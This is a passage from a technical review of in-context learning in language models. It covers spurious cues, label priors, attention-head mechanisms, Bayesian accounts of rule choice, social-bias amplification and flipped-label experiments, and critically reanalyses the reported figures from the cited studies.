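where Δ for a label is the accuracy on texts with that label that mention the concept, minus the accuracy on texts with that label that don't. A positive value means that the concept pushes predictions towards "positive". For ratings on a five-point scale, they averaged over pairs of labels.

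GPT-3.5 then received eight demonstrations. In the biased prompts, the four that mentioned the concept had one label, and the four that did not had the other. In the balanced prompts, each label appeared equally often in both groups. Each figure below is an average over three selections of demonstrations.

| Concept | Label paired with it | Bias, balanced prompt | Bias, biased prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
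| Food, restaurant reviews (CeBaB) | positive | 0.66 | 3.24 |
| Food, Yelp reviews | positive | 2.97 | 1.70 |
| Size, shoe reviews | negative | 0.95 | −2.64 |
| Style, shoe reviews | positive | 11.58 | 12.56 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that biased prompts enlarge the concept bias, but the effect is small and uneven. They tested twelve concepts in four review datasets, though their text and table are inconsistent about which label was paired with "service" in two of the datasets. Of the other ten concepts, seven shifted toward the label they were paired with, and the average shift was about one point.

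For style in shoe reviews, nearly all of the bias appeared even with a balanced prompt. It may come from training, or positive reviews that mention style may be easier to classify than negative ones. An experimenter who looked only at the biased prompt would attribute the whole bias of 12.56 to the demonstrations, which added only about one point.

Training a model on biased data had much larger effects. When the researchers trained DistilBERT, a small classifier, on restaurant reviews in which every mention of food was positive, the bias rose from −0.71 to 14.94. They suggest that a handful of demonstrations is too few to link a concept strongly to a label. But the comparison involves two very different models, and Tang and colleagues obtained drops of 20 points or more from four demonstrations. A fixed string at the end of a text is probably much easier for a model to match than a subject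 that is worded differently in each review.

### How information reaches the label

These language models are transformers, which process a prompt in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head assigns weights that sum to 1 to the available tokens and passes on a weighted average of their contents.

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. When the prompt contains A followed by B and then A again, the head predicts B. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) describe how two layers produce this behavior. A head in the first layer copies the identity of A to the position of B. When A reappears, a head in the second layer finds the position with that copy and outputs the B there. The researchers trained a small two-layer transformer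 to label items from item-label pairs, and its error fell as this mechanism formed.

Literal copying cannot explain the trigger experiment on its own. In a prompt of film reviews, every label follows the same colon after "Sentiment", so a head that matches only the preceding token cannot distinguish "positive" from "negative". Information about the review, or about the trigger in it, must reach the label before the head can do so.

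In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that label words collect this information. When they blocked attention from the label words to the preceding text in the first five layers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, the models' answers changed far more than when they isolated random words. Blocking it in the last five layers had little effect. In the deeper layers, attention from the final position to each label word predicted the answer well, with a score near 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

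The blocking experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation, because attention can change without affecting behaviour. In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to make its attention differ as much as possible between correct and mismatched demonstrations. The difference reached 1.413, just below the theoretical maximum of 1.414. On a question-answering test, the model still did no better with correct demonstrations than with mismatched ones. Its attention had moved to formatting and the body of the demonstrations instead of the labels.

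*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) corrects the account of label words with experiments on Llama 3 and Falcon models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The best summary of a review forms at the token just before the label, such as the colon, and attention heads then copy it into the label token. About as many heads did this when the label was wrong as when it was right, so the copying does not depend on the label being correct. In the last step, the model matches the test input to similar stored summaries and copies their labels.

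The study also suggests why late demonstrations have a stronger influence. The summaries of two texts are more alike when the texts are close together in the prompt, even if their contents differ. The last demonstration is closest to the query, so it has an advantage in the matching step.

### Heads that copy wrong labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models demonstrations in which all inputs of one class had the same wrong label. They then read off the model's provisional answer after each layer. Accuracy in the early layers was similar with correct and incorrect labels, but it diverged sharply in later layers. In GPT-J, the divergence began between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all of the 14 datasets.

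When the demonstrations had swapped labels, the late layers lowered accuracy. Disabling everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%. Disabling only the attention heads in those layers raised it almost as much, to 47.6%, and lowered accuracy by about one point when the labels were correct. The gain was much smaller in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, where disabling the late layers raised accuracy from 45.2% to 46.1%.

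To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues scored each one by how strongly it attends to the labels of demonstrations from the same class as the test input:

score = Σ attention to same-class labels − [1/(L − 1)] Σ attention to other labels

where L is the number of labels. They selected the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, using a toy dataset. Removing these heads narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels by an average of 38.9% on the 14 real datasets, whereas removing five random heads barely helped. The five heads also raised the score of the false label directly, so the evidence covers both what they attend to and what they output. Over half of the gap remained, which means that other parts of the model contribute too.

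In the trigger experiment, by contrast, every demonstration has its correct label. The copied label is wrong only because the trigger makes a negative test review resemble the positive demonstrations. The same copying heads could be involved in both failures, but the error here would arise earlier, when the model compares the test review with the demonstrations.

### Revisions since 2025

Induction heads had been the leading explanation of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function-vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads output a compact representation of the task. Adding this output to the model's computation can reproduce the effect of demonstrations without including them in the prompt.

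Some heads act as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt removed each type while preserving the leading heads of the other. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy substantially, while removing induction heads hurt it about as little as removing random heads. Earlier studies had often measured instead how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads do matter for that. This does not overturn the findings on wrong labels, because Halawi and colleagues chose their heads for matching classes of input, while Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by their response to repeated random tokens.

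Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe induction heads that copy whole words and their meanings, in addition to the familiar heads that copy token by token. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports "symbolic" induction heads whose outputs resemble function vectors. Heads that handle meaning could plausibly carry a cue such as "food", but neither study tested such a cue.

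*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces the process from demonstration to answer in three newer models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The prompts paired two classes of sentence with labels that were often meaningless, such as "foo" and "bar". Each label token comes to encode both the label and the class of the sentence before it. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class into the label token. About ninety in the upper layers compare that class with the class of the test sentence and copy the labels whose class matches. Another two dozen work against the most recent label, and removing them leaves the model biased towards it.

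The researchers tested what information the label token carries by replacing one demonstration's sentence and keeping its label. A sentence of the other class moved the log-odds of the answer by 2.87, while a different sentence of the same class moved them by only 0.08. This suggests that the label token carries mainly the class. A spurious cue could still affect the answer, because what counts as the class depends on the demonstrations, and the classes in these prompts included topic and language as well as sentiment. If a trigger separates the two labels as cleanly as sentiment does, the model could store the trigger, the sentiment or some mixture.

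Gao and Gao also found that each copying head divides a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, however many there are. If triggers work through the same heads, four marked demonstrations would have about as much influence as one. That would partly explain Tang and colleagues' results, but not why one marked demonstration did more harm.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) provides more direct evidence of how a cue acts once it is in the input. The study used actors' names in film reviews as cues and identified attention heads that focus on them. These heads push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review, and selectively disabling them reduced the names' influence.

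## How existing preferences strengthen a cue

Attention heads can carry a cue from the demonstrations to the answer, but this doesn't explain why some cues have a large effect and others almost none. The model's preferences from training may account for part of the difference. Song and colleagues conjecture that instinctive biases help models acquire shortcuts, which could happen in several ways. A preference for a label might add to a cue's effect enough to change the answer. A preference for one kind of rule might determine which of two features the model uses. Or an existing association between a cue and a label might make that pairing easier to learn.

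### Addition across a threshold

Suppose a model reads a mildly negative review. Based on the content alone, the log-odds of the wrong label, "positive", are −0.8. The label prior adds 0.5, and a cue learned from the demonstrations adds another 0.5, bringing the total to 0.2.

| Influences | Log-odds of "positive" | Probability of "positive" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | −0.8 | 31% | negative |
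| Content and label prior | −0.3 | 43% | negative |
| Content and cue | −0.3 | 43% | negative |
| Content, label prior and cue | 0.2 | 55% | positive |

The prior and the cue together change the answer, though neither does alone. They don't interact in the log-odds, because the cue adds 0.5 with or without the prior. The answer flips only because the model outputs the more likely label, however narrow the margin.

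Error rates can make a prior and a cue appear to amplify each other even when their log-odds simply add. In a hypothetical test set of negative reviews, the log-odds that the content gives "positive" are normally distributed with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the prior and the cue each add 0.5, the model mislabels 2.3% of the reviews from content alone, 6.7% with either influence, and 15.9% with both. Each influence alone adds 4.4 percentage points, but the two together add 13.6, which looks like amplification. On a harder set with a mean of 0, each alone adds 19.1 points and the two together add 34.1, which is less than the sum, even though the log-odds add in the same way.

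A large prior can also hide a cue. If a cue added 1.0 towards "neutral", GPT-J would still answer "hate" on tweet vocabulary because of its existing bias of 2.94 towards that label, and an experimenter who only counted answers would miss the shortcut.

Calibration can correct this kind of error without changing the cue. In the first example, subtracting the prior of 0.5 returns the log-odds to −0.3, which changes the answer back to "negative".

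There is evidence that priors and demonstrations do add up in this way. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push its output towards some behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treated steering as a change to the model's prior and combined it with demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B answered yes-or-no questions after demonstrations whose answers fitted a chosen personality. An additive formula predicted its behaviour closely:

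log-odds of the target behaviour = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's starting preference, m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of demonstrations. The constants a, γ and α are fitted to the data. Each further demonstration adds less evidence than the one before. Near log-odds of 0, a small change in the steering or the number of demonstrations can change the behaviour abruptly.

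The formula also worked for a sentiment task with permuted labels, but it describes averages over many prompts. The experiments show that a shift in the prior and evidence from demonstrations can simply add. They did not include a spurious cue, which could behave differently.

### A prior over rules

In the example with the mildly negative review, the cue adds 0.5 whatever the model prefers. Training may also influence how far the model relies on the cue in the first place. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, described in-context learning as inference about a hidden task. On this latent-task account, training leaves the model with a range of tasks, some more probable than others, and the demonstrations shift probability towards the tasks that fit them. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*,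 write the prediction as an average over tasks:

p(y | D, x) = Σ_t p(y | x, t) p(t | D, x)

where t runs over the tasks and p(t | D, x) is the probability of task t given the prompt. Suppose there are only two candidates, a rule based on sentiment and a rule based on the final punctuation mark. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds between them:

odds after the demonstrations = prior odds × Π_i [ p(x_i, y_i | sentiment) / p(x_i, y_i | punctuation) ]

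The product includes one likelihood ratio for each demonstration. Suppose every positive review in the prompt ends with an exclamation mark and every negative one with a full stop. A rule based on sentiment and a rule based on punctuation then predict every label equally well. If the reviews themselves are also equally likely under both rules, each ratio is 1, and the odds stay at the value set by training no matter how many such demonstrations the prompt contains.

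Now suppose the prior odds are 20 to 1 for sentiment and there is 10% label noise, so each label matches the true rule with probability 0.9. An ambiguous demonstration is equally probable under both rules, so it leaves the odds unchanged. A counterexample, such as a glowing review that ends with a full stop and is labeled "negative", has probability 0.1 under the sentiment rule and 0.9 under the punctuation rule, so it divides the odds for sentiment by 9. Two counterexamples divide them by 81, which turns 20 to 1 for sentiment into about 4 to 1 for punctuation.

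The table gives the probability that the answer follows punctuation when a test review's sentiment and punctuation disagree.

| Counterexamples in the prompt | Prior 20 to 1 for sentiment | Even prior | Prior 20 to 1 for punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 35% | 82% | 90% |
| 2 | 74% | 89% | 90% |
| 3 | 88% | 90% | 90% |

When a prompt contains no counterexamples to a cue, one model may rely on the shortcut weakly while another relies on it almost completely. The prior amplifies the cue's effect, rather than simply adding to it, by changing how much the answer depends on the cue. Calibration can't correct this because it doesn't change which rule the model uses.

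### When demonstrations outweigh the prior

Tong and colleagues give an example of such ambiguity. The pairs "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fit both a rule about capitals and a rule about largest cities, so the answer for the USA could be Washington or New York. The pairs "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rule out capitals.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the influence of the prior disappears as the number of demonstrations N grows. The main one is that any two tasks produce different distributions of demonstrations. The gap between the model's prediction and the correct one for the true task t* is then at most

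| p(y | D, x) − p(y | x, t*) | ≤ β e^(−αN)

with high probability once N is large enough, where α and β are positive constants. The prior affects only β, while α depends on how easily the demonstrations distinguish the true task from its closest competitor. A perfect spurious cue violates the assumption. If the prompt never contains a case in which the cue and the task disagree, α is effectively zero and adding demonstrations doesn't help.

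In one experiment, two Qwen models had to name the sport associated with a country or the person associated with a company. Qwen-235B-A22B gave the expected sport 60.2% of the time after eight demonstrations that fitted only one rule, but 20.2% of the time after eight that fitted several. For people, the figures were 84.5% and 64.8%. The smaller Qwen-30B-A3B showed the same pattern. Only answers that followed the intended rule counted as correct, so the low scores could mean that the models followed another rule or no consistent rule.

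Another experiment used the preference for reading operators with their usual meanings, which any model trained on mathematics should have. The prompts contained three-digit addition problems with every plus sign replaced by a multiplication sign, but the answers were still the sums. The output of Qwen3-235B-A22B was highly sensitive to the sign when there were few demonstrations, and this sensitivity fell as their number rose towards 50. When the wrong operator varied from one demonstration to the next, the sensitivity increased instead.

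Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, extended the account to instructions and tasks outside the model's training. An instruction is "unsupported" if training never paired it with the intended task. For instance, a speaker of Indian English may write "revert" to mean "reply", whereas in programming text the word usually means "undo". A single unsupported instruction shifts the odds between tasks by a fixed factor, even if it is repeated in every demonstration. Evidence from the demonstrations keeps growing, so it eventually outweighs the shift. If each demonstration comes with a different unsupported instruction, the shifts can accumulate as fast as the evidence.

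This result assumes an idealised extension of the model to prompts on which training does not determine its behaviour. A real model will behave this way only if its responses to those prompts are close to those of the idealised extension.

A task that had zero probability in training has prior odds of zero, so no amount of evidence can raise them. The paper's suggestion is to divide such a task into steps that training did cover. This limit also protects against spurious cues, since a model can't adopt a punctuation rule from demonstrations if that rule isn't among its candidates.

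A few clear demonstrations can be enough even when most are ambiguous. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports that Gemma-2 2B was still 95% accurate when seven of its ten demonstrations were ambiguous. The researchers then replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity recorded on other prompts. Replacing the signal from the ambiguous demonstrations made little difference, but replacing the signal from the clear ones with its counterpart from ambiguous prompts reduced accuracy almost to zero. This fits the Bayesian calculation, in which ambiguous demonstrations leave the odds unchanged and three clear ones multiply them by 729.

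### Measured feature biases in GPT-3

The latent-task account predicts that when two features fit the demonstrations equally well, training determines which one the model uses. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman et al., 2023) tested this on two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002.

Each prompt held 16 demonstrations in which two features predicted the label equally well. Eight had the label "1" and eight had the label "0", in random order. In one prompt, for example, the positive reviews were all about films and the negative ones all about restaurants. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 inputs where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, and averaged over three sets of demonstrations. For a feature h, the measure was

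h-accuracy = share of test inputs on which the model's answer equals h(x)

The two features always disagree on the test inputs, so their h-accuracies add up to 100%. A score of 50% means no preference for either.

This design separates a preference for a rule from a preference for a label. Half of the test inputs have 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second, and the other half have the reverse. A model that always answered "1" would therefore score 50% on both features. Si and colleagues also used contextual calibration to remove any remaining label prior.

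The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the intended feature for some of the pairs. In entailment, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Intended feature | Rival feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Sentiment | Film or restaurant | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Sentiment | Words in capitals | 92.0 | 98.4 |
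| Toxicity | Race mentioned | 53.0 | 50.9 |
| Toxicity | Length | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Entailment | Shared words | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Entailment | Negation | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | Shared words | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | Length of the passage | 37.8 | 74.6 |

Both models strongly preferred sentiment to nearly every rival feature, though the base model split about evenly between sentiment and subject matter. On tasks with pairs of texts, the base model mostly followed shallow features, while the instruction-tuned model followed the meaning. Averaged over all rivals, the base model, davinci, followed the intended feature 31.9% of the time on entailment and 38.2% on yes-or-no questions. The instruction-tuned model, text-davinci-002, followed it 66.1% and 73.4% of the time.

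The two models received the same kinds of ambiguous prompts, so the difference between them is good evidence that training influences which cue a model adopts. It is weaker evidence for the role of instruction tuning in particular, because the models also differed in their pretraining data.

The scores don't separate preference from ability either. A model that can recognise government documents but can't judge entailment will follow genre, regardless of which feature it would follow if both were equally easy to detect. Si and colleagues chose the largest GPT-3 models partly because smaller ones often did no better than chance on such tasks. Scores near 50%, as with toxicity and race, are also ambiguous, since a model guessing at random would score the same.

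A preference can thus protect a model or mislead it, depending on what the user wants. In the prompts where punctuation predicted the label perfectly, a user who wanted the model to follow sentiment got that result in at least 98% of the cases where the two cues conflicted, while one who wanted it to follow punctuation would have had almost no success. No known study has repeated these measurements on newer models.

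### Where the Bayesian picture fails

The protection was stronger than one would expect from the worked example. When Si and colleagues replaced eight of the 16 demonstrations with counterexamples that supported punctuation over sentiment, the share of text-davinci-002's answers that followed punctuation rose only from 0.9% to 2.0%.

With 10% label noise, eight counterexamples should shift the odds against the sentiment rule by a factor of 9 to the eighth power, or about 43 million. For the rule to remain ahead, either its prior odds would have to be even larger or the assumed noise much higher. With prior odds of 20 to 1, the noise would have to exceed about 41%, and labels that noisy carry little information.

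A simpler possibility is that the punctuation rule was hardly among the model's candidate rules. Similar counterexamples favouring subject matter (film or restaurant) raised that rule's share from 7.6% to 99.3% in the same model, so text-davinci-002 could evidently change its rule when it had a suitable alternative. The latent-task account can describe both results by giving punctuation a tiny prior and subject matter a larger one, but nobody has measured these priors independently, so the account explains the results only after the fact.

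GPT-3 followed sentiment over punctuation almost every time, but in Tang and colleagues' experiment, a sentence trigger often misled even OPT-13B. In both experiments, the cue and the sentiment predicted the labels equally well. The cue's position can't explain the difference on its own, because punctuation also comes at the end of the text, where cues affected Tang and colleagues' models most.

The studies differ in the models, the number of demonstrations and the cue. Exclamation marks are common in both very positive and very negative reviews, so training may have made models less likely to use them to predict labels. Sentences about shortcuts, like the inserted one, are not common in reviews of either kind. This explanation is speculative, but comparing both cues in one model could test it.

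### Affinity between a cue and a label

Some cues suggest a particular label even before the demonstrations. Words of praise suggest "positive", and a medical term may suggest "sick". The demonstrations might establish such a pairing more quickly than an arbitrary one. This effect would require an existing association between the cue and the label, not just a general preference for "positive" or a general tendency to notice praise.

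The claim is hard to test because the existing association adds to whatever the demonstrations teach, just as a label prior does. The model has an affinity in the sense of faster learning only if the demonstrations themselves have a larger effect when the pairing agrees with the association.

A test inside the prompt would therefore need one version that pairs the cue with one label, one that pairs it with the other, and one that balances it between them. The balanced version measures the association the model already had. In the concept experiments, only the shoe reviews offer a relevant comparison, because style favoured "positive" there even with a balanced prompt. Pairing style with "positive" increased the effect by no more than the average increase for the other concepts. This gives no sign of faster learning, but the result comes from a single concept and is based on accuracy instead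 of log-odds.

Si and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Among several changes to the prompt, they tested label words that refer to the cue. When "movie" and "other" replaced "1" and "0", the share of text-davinci-002's answers that followed subject matter rose from 7.6% to 99.5%. When the labels referred to punctuation, the share that followed punctuation rose from 0.9% to only 3.4%. The effect could be affinity, but such labels also indicate which task the user has in mind, so they may have changed the model's prior over rules without making any cue easier to connect with a label.

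### Spurious tool use as an analogue

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in reinforcement learning, where training changes the model's weights according to a reward. In *Spurious Tool Use*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from code.

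In each training run, the researchers added one irrelevant cue to every question of one kind. Some cues, such as a tag naming a web index as the source, suggested a search. Others, such as a Python notebook header, suggested code. After training, they gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue and recorded the difference in how often it searched the web. The table covers the runs in which the cue accompanied the factual questions. DeepMath is the set of problems used in training, and GSM8K is a separate set of easier word problems.

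| Cue | What it suggests | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | search | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| "Reference" tag | search | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Request to put the answer in tags | search (indirectly) | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| Notebook header | code | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| "Code" tag | code | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| First line of a Python script | code | 0.4 | 0.3 |

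All six cues predicted factual questions perfectly, but only those that suggested a search produced a large effect. Before training, the search cues changed the model's searches on mathematics problems by less than half a point, so the later difference was not just an existing habit added to a newly learned one. Training without any cue didn't produce the effect.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a match in meaning between cue and tool amplifies the shortcut. The experiment supports this but has no neutral cue for comparison. A notebook header may have suggested Python strongly enough to compete with the search it accompanied in training. In that case, the mismatched cue would have weakened the shortcut, even if a matched cue does not strengthen it. The request to put the answer in tags also fits the conclusion poorly. It had the largest effect on DeepMath, yet it isn't explicitly about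 searching, though the researchers link the format to systems that retrieve documents. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between cues are weak evidence.

The model also had to learn to use the tool before it learned the shortcut. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on the DeepMath mathematics problems stayed between 45% and 50%. Cues attached to the mathematics problems, whether they suggested code or search, produced no comparable rise in needless use of Python. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that competence makes a model more vulnerable to shortcuts.

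That conclusion may not apply to prompts. In the trigger experiment, GPT2-base picked up a cue although it could barely classify reviews. Reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to reward, and a model without the skill rarely produces them. In a prompt, each demonstration supplies the correct label, so a model can pick up the cue without being able to do the task.

The cue's effect also depended on how strongly it correlated with factual questions. Yang and colleagues varied what share of the questions with the answer-tag request were factual. When the share was 80% or more, the cue raised searches on DeepMath by at least 11.7 points, compared with at most 2.1 points when it was 70% or less. It is unknown whether in-context learning has a similar threshold.

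### Demonstrations and social bias

A model's existing associations between social groups and emotions could reinforce the demonstrations in a prompt. *The Silent Amplifier* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the choice of demonstrations amplifies gender and racial bias.

The researchers started from simple sentences of the form "he feels happy", with names and pronouns associated with different groups, and had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite them in more natural language. The models had to classify the emotion in each of the resulting 8,640 sentences as joy, anger, sadness or fear. The researchers tested GPT-Neo, GPT-J, OPT and Llama 2 models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, all old by present standards. They chose demonstrations at random, by similarity to the test sentence, by how predictable the text was to the model, or with a method called DPP that accounts for both relevance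 and variety.

They measured bias in three ways: the difference in overall accuracy between two groups, the largest difference in how often the model recognised a particular emotion, and the largest difference in how often it mistook one particular emotion for another. For recognition, the formula is

recognition gap = max_y | p(predicts y | emotion y, group 1) − p(predicts y | emotion y, group 2) |

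More accurate prompts were not always fairer. For OPT-13B, choosing demonstrations by similarity rather than at random raised accuracy from 0.82 to 0.87, but it also raised the average gender gap in recognition from 0.17 to 0.21.

The claim that demonstrations amplify bias comes from comparing prompts with and without them on the highest bias found across random seeds, not the average. With random demonstrations, the recognition gap for OPT-6.7B averaged 0.18 but reached 0.47 with one seed. A high maximum matters to anyone who must rely on a single prompt. But prompts with demonstrations vary in more ways than prompts without them, so their maximum can rise even if the demonstrations add no bias on average.

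Guo and colleagues illustrate the effect with results for OPT-6.7B. The table gives the share of sentences whose emotion the model recognised correctly.

| Emotion | Women, no demonstrations | Men, no demonstrations | Women, with demonstrations | Men, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Fear | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Joy | 0.83 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
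| Sadness | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

With demonstrations, the gender gap in recognising sadness grew from 16 to 46 points, and the model mistook 54% of the sad sentences about men for fear. The researchers interpret this as a stronger spurious correlation between gender and emotion. But the model recognised sadness more often in men without demonstrations and more often in women with them, so the demonstrations produced a new, larger preference here rather than amplifying an existing one. They also reduced the gap for anger from 32 points to 9 and eliminated the gaps for fear and joy.

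The study didn't examine whether gender coincided with an emotion in the demonstrations that produced the largest gaps, so the bias could come from an accidental cue in the prompt, a stereotype the demonstrations activated, or both. The results show that an unlucky choice of demonstrations can make a classifier much less fair, but not that the model's earlier bias was the reason.

To reduce the bias, Guo and colleagues developed ReBE, a short sequence of trained vectors placed in the prompt as if they were words. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training uses 400 labelled sentences and combines two objectives:

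total loss = α × accuracy loss + (1 − α) × bias loss

The accuracy loss trains the model to predict correct labels. The bias loss brings the model's representations of sentences closer together when they express the same emotion but concern different groups, and pushes them apart when they concern the same group but express different emotions. The weight α sets the balance between the two losses. The table gives the results for gender bias in OPT-6.7B, and each gap shown is the highest across seeds.

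| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Recognition gap | Gap in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.81 | 0.468 | 0.465 |
| Gender-balanced | 0.80 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| Random, with ReBE | 0.78 | 0.322 | 0.447 |
| DPP | 0.87 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| DPP, with ReBE | 0.87 | 0.250 | 0.247 |

With random demonstrations, ReBE reduced the largest recognition gap by about a third. Balancing the genders in the demonstrations achieved nearly the same reduction without any training and reduced the gap in mistakes slightly more. Choosing the demonstrations with DPP lowered both gaps further and raised accuracy, so ReBE had little left to improve. ReBE also requires access to the model's internal word representations, which users of most commercial models don't have.

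## Conflicts between preferences and demonstrations, and the effect of model size

Demonstrations can also contradict what a model learned in training. In a flipped-label test, researchers reverse the labels in the prompt, so that positive reviews are labeled "negative" and negative reviews are labeled "positive". A model that learns this mapping should label a new positive review "negative", while one that relies on the labels' usual meanings should label it "positive".

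Unlike shuffled labels, flipped labels follow a consistent rule, so a model needs task learning, not just task recognition, to follow it.

Early results suggested that a model's size determines whether demonstrations can override its pretrained preferences. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that models on the scale of GPT-3 could eventually adopt flipped labels but smaller ones could not, as Krishna Kumar recounts in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025). Kossen and colleagues (2023), whom Krishna Kumar also quotes, concluded that label relations from pretraining have a lasting effect that "cannot be surmounted by in-context observations". Both findings could be true, since examples may reverse most of a model's answers while the old association still causes some errors.

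### An override rate that is always zero

Krishna Kumar ran the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. Each prompt opened with an ordinary instruction, such as to classify a review as POS or NEG, followed by one to eight demonstrations. The flipped demonstrations therefore contradicted the instruction as well as the model's training.

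The paper's main measure is the semantic override rate:

override rate = P(answer = true label and answer = flipped label)

This rate was exactly zero, which Krishna Kumar takes as evidence that prompts cannot change what labels mean to small models. But in a task with two labels, the true label and the flipped label always differ, so no answer can match both, and even a model that had learned the flipped mapping perfectly would score zero. The same is true of the entailment tasks, where each of the three labels was replaced by the next in a cycle.

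A more useful measure is the share of answers that match the flipped label. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as percentages. The last three columns use eight demonstrations. ETHOS contains hate speech, MRPC contains possible paraphrases, and AG News has four topics.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no demonstrations | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, flipped labels | Answers matching the flipped label |
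|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| IMDB | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| ETHOS | 66.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 | 46.3 |
| MRPC | 69.2 | 64.6 | 44.7 | 55.3 |
| QQP | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 |
| AG News | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 |

On SST2 film reviews, the model followed the flipped labels about 52% of the time, close to chance, so it had neither learned the new mapping nor kept to the old one. Without demonstrations, about 10% of its answers would have matched the flipped labels, so eight demonstrations raised the figure by 43 points.

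The model may have averaged near 50% because it guessed, gave the same label to nearly every review, or followed the flipped rule with some of the five random selections of demonstrations and the ordinary rule with others. Krishna Kumar describes the answers as incoherent. The best support for this description comes from AG News, where 35% of the answers were neither the true topic nor the flipped one.

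Accuracy was also still falling when the experiment stopped. On the sentiment tasks, one flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Eight examples were not enough, but the results don't rule out that 30 would be.

Krishna Kumar also argues that correct demonstrations mainly refine what the model would have answered anyway. On SST2, 89.8% of the answers after eight correct demonstrations matched those the model gave without any. But both sets of answers were over 90% accurate, and two classifiers that accurate would agree on about 84% of reviews even if their errors were unrelated. On QQP, where the model began below chance, only 34.9% of the answers matched, so correct demonstrations changed most of them.

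### Gains from a low starting point

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with models of only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They tested three transformers, two state-space models and two hybrids. A state-space model keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens, and a hybrid combines the two designs.

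The tasks included sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, with up to 32 demonstrations. The researchers mapped each correct answer to a fixed wrong one and scored the models against the new mapping. All seven models scored higher with demonstrations than without them. The models with attention improved most as the number of demonstrations grew.

The disagreement with Krishna Kumar comes largely from the choice of measure. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on an ordinary two-label task. Its accuracy against flipped labels starts at 20%. Demonstrations that only make it guess at random would raise that score to 50%, a gain of 30 points, even though the model has not learned to flip the labels. The Llama model above gained 43 points on SST2 by this measure and still ended near chance.

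Confusion could also explain why two of the models, Mamba2 and Zamba2, gained almost nothing from correct demonstrations but did gain from flipped ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that both models can learn unfamiliar associations from the prompt, and the rise in gains with more examples is consistent with this. But a model whose score drifts from 20% towards 50% would also show rising gains, so only scores clearly above chance would confirm that it had learned the new mapping.

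### Categories that never appear

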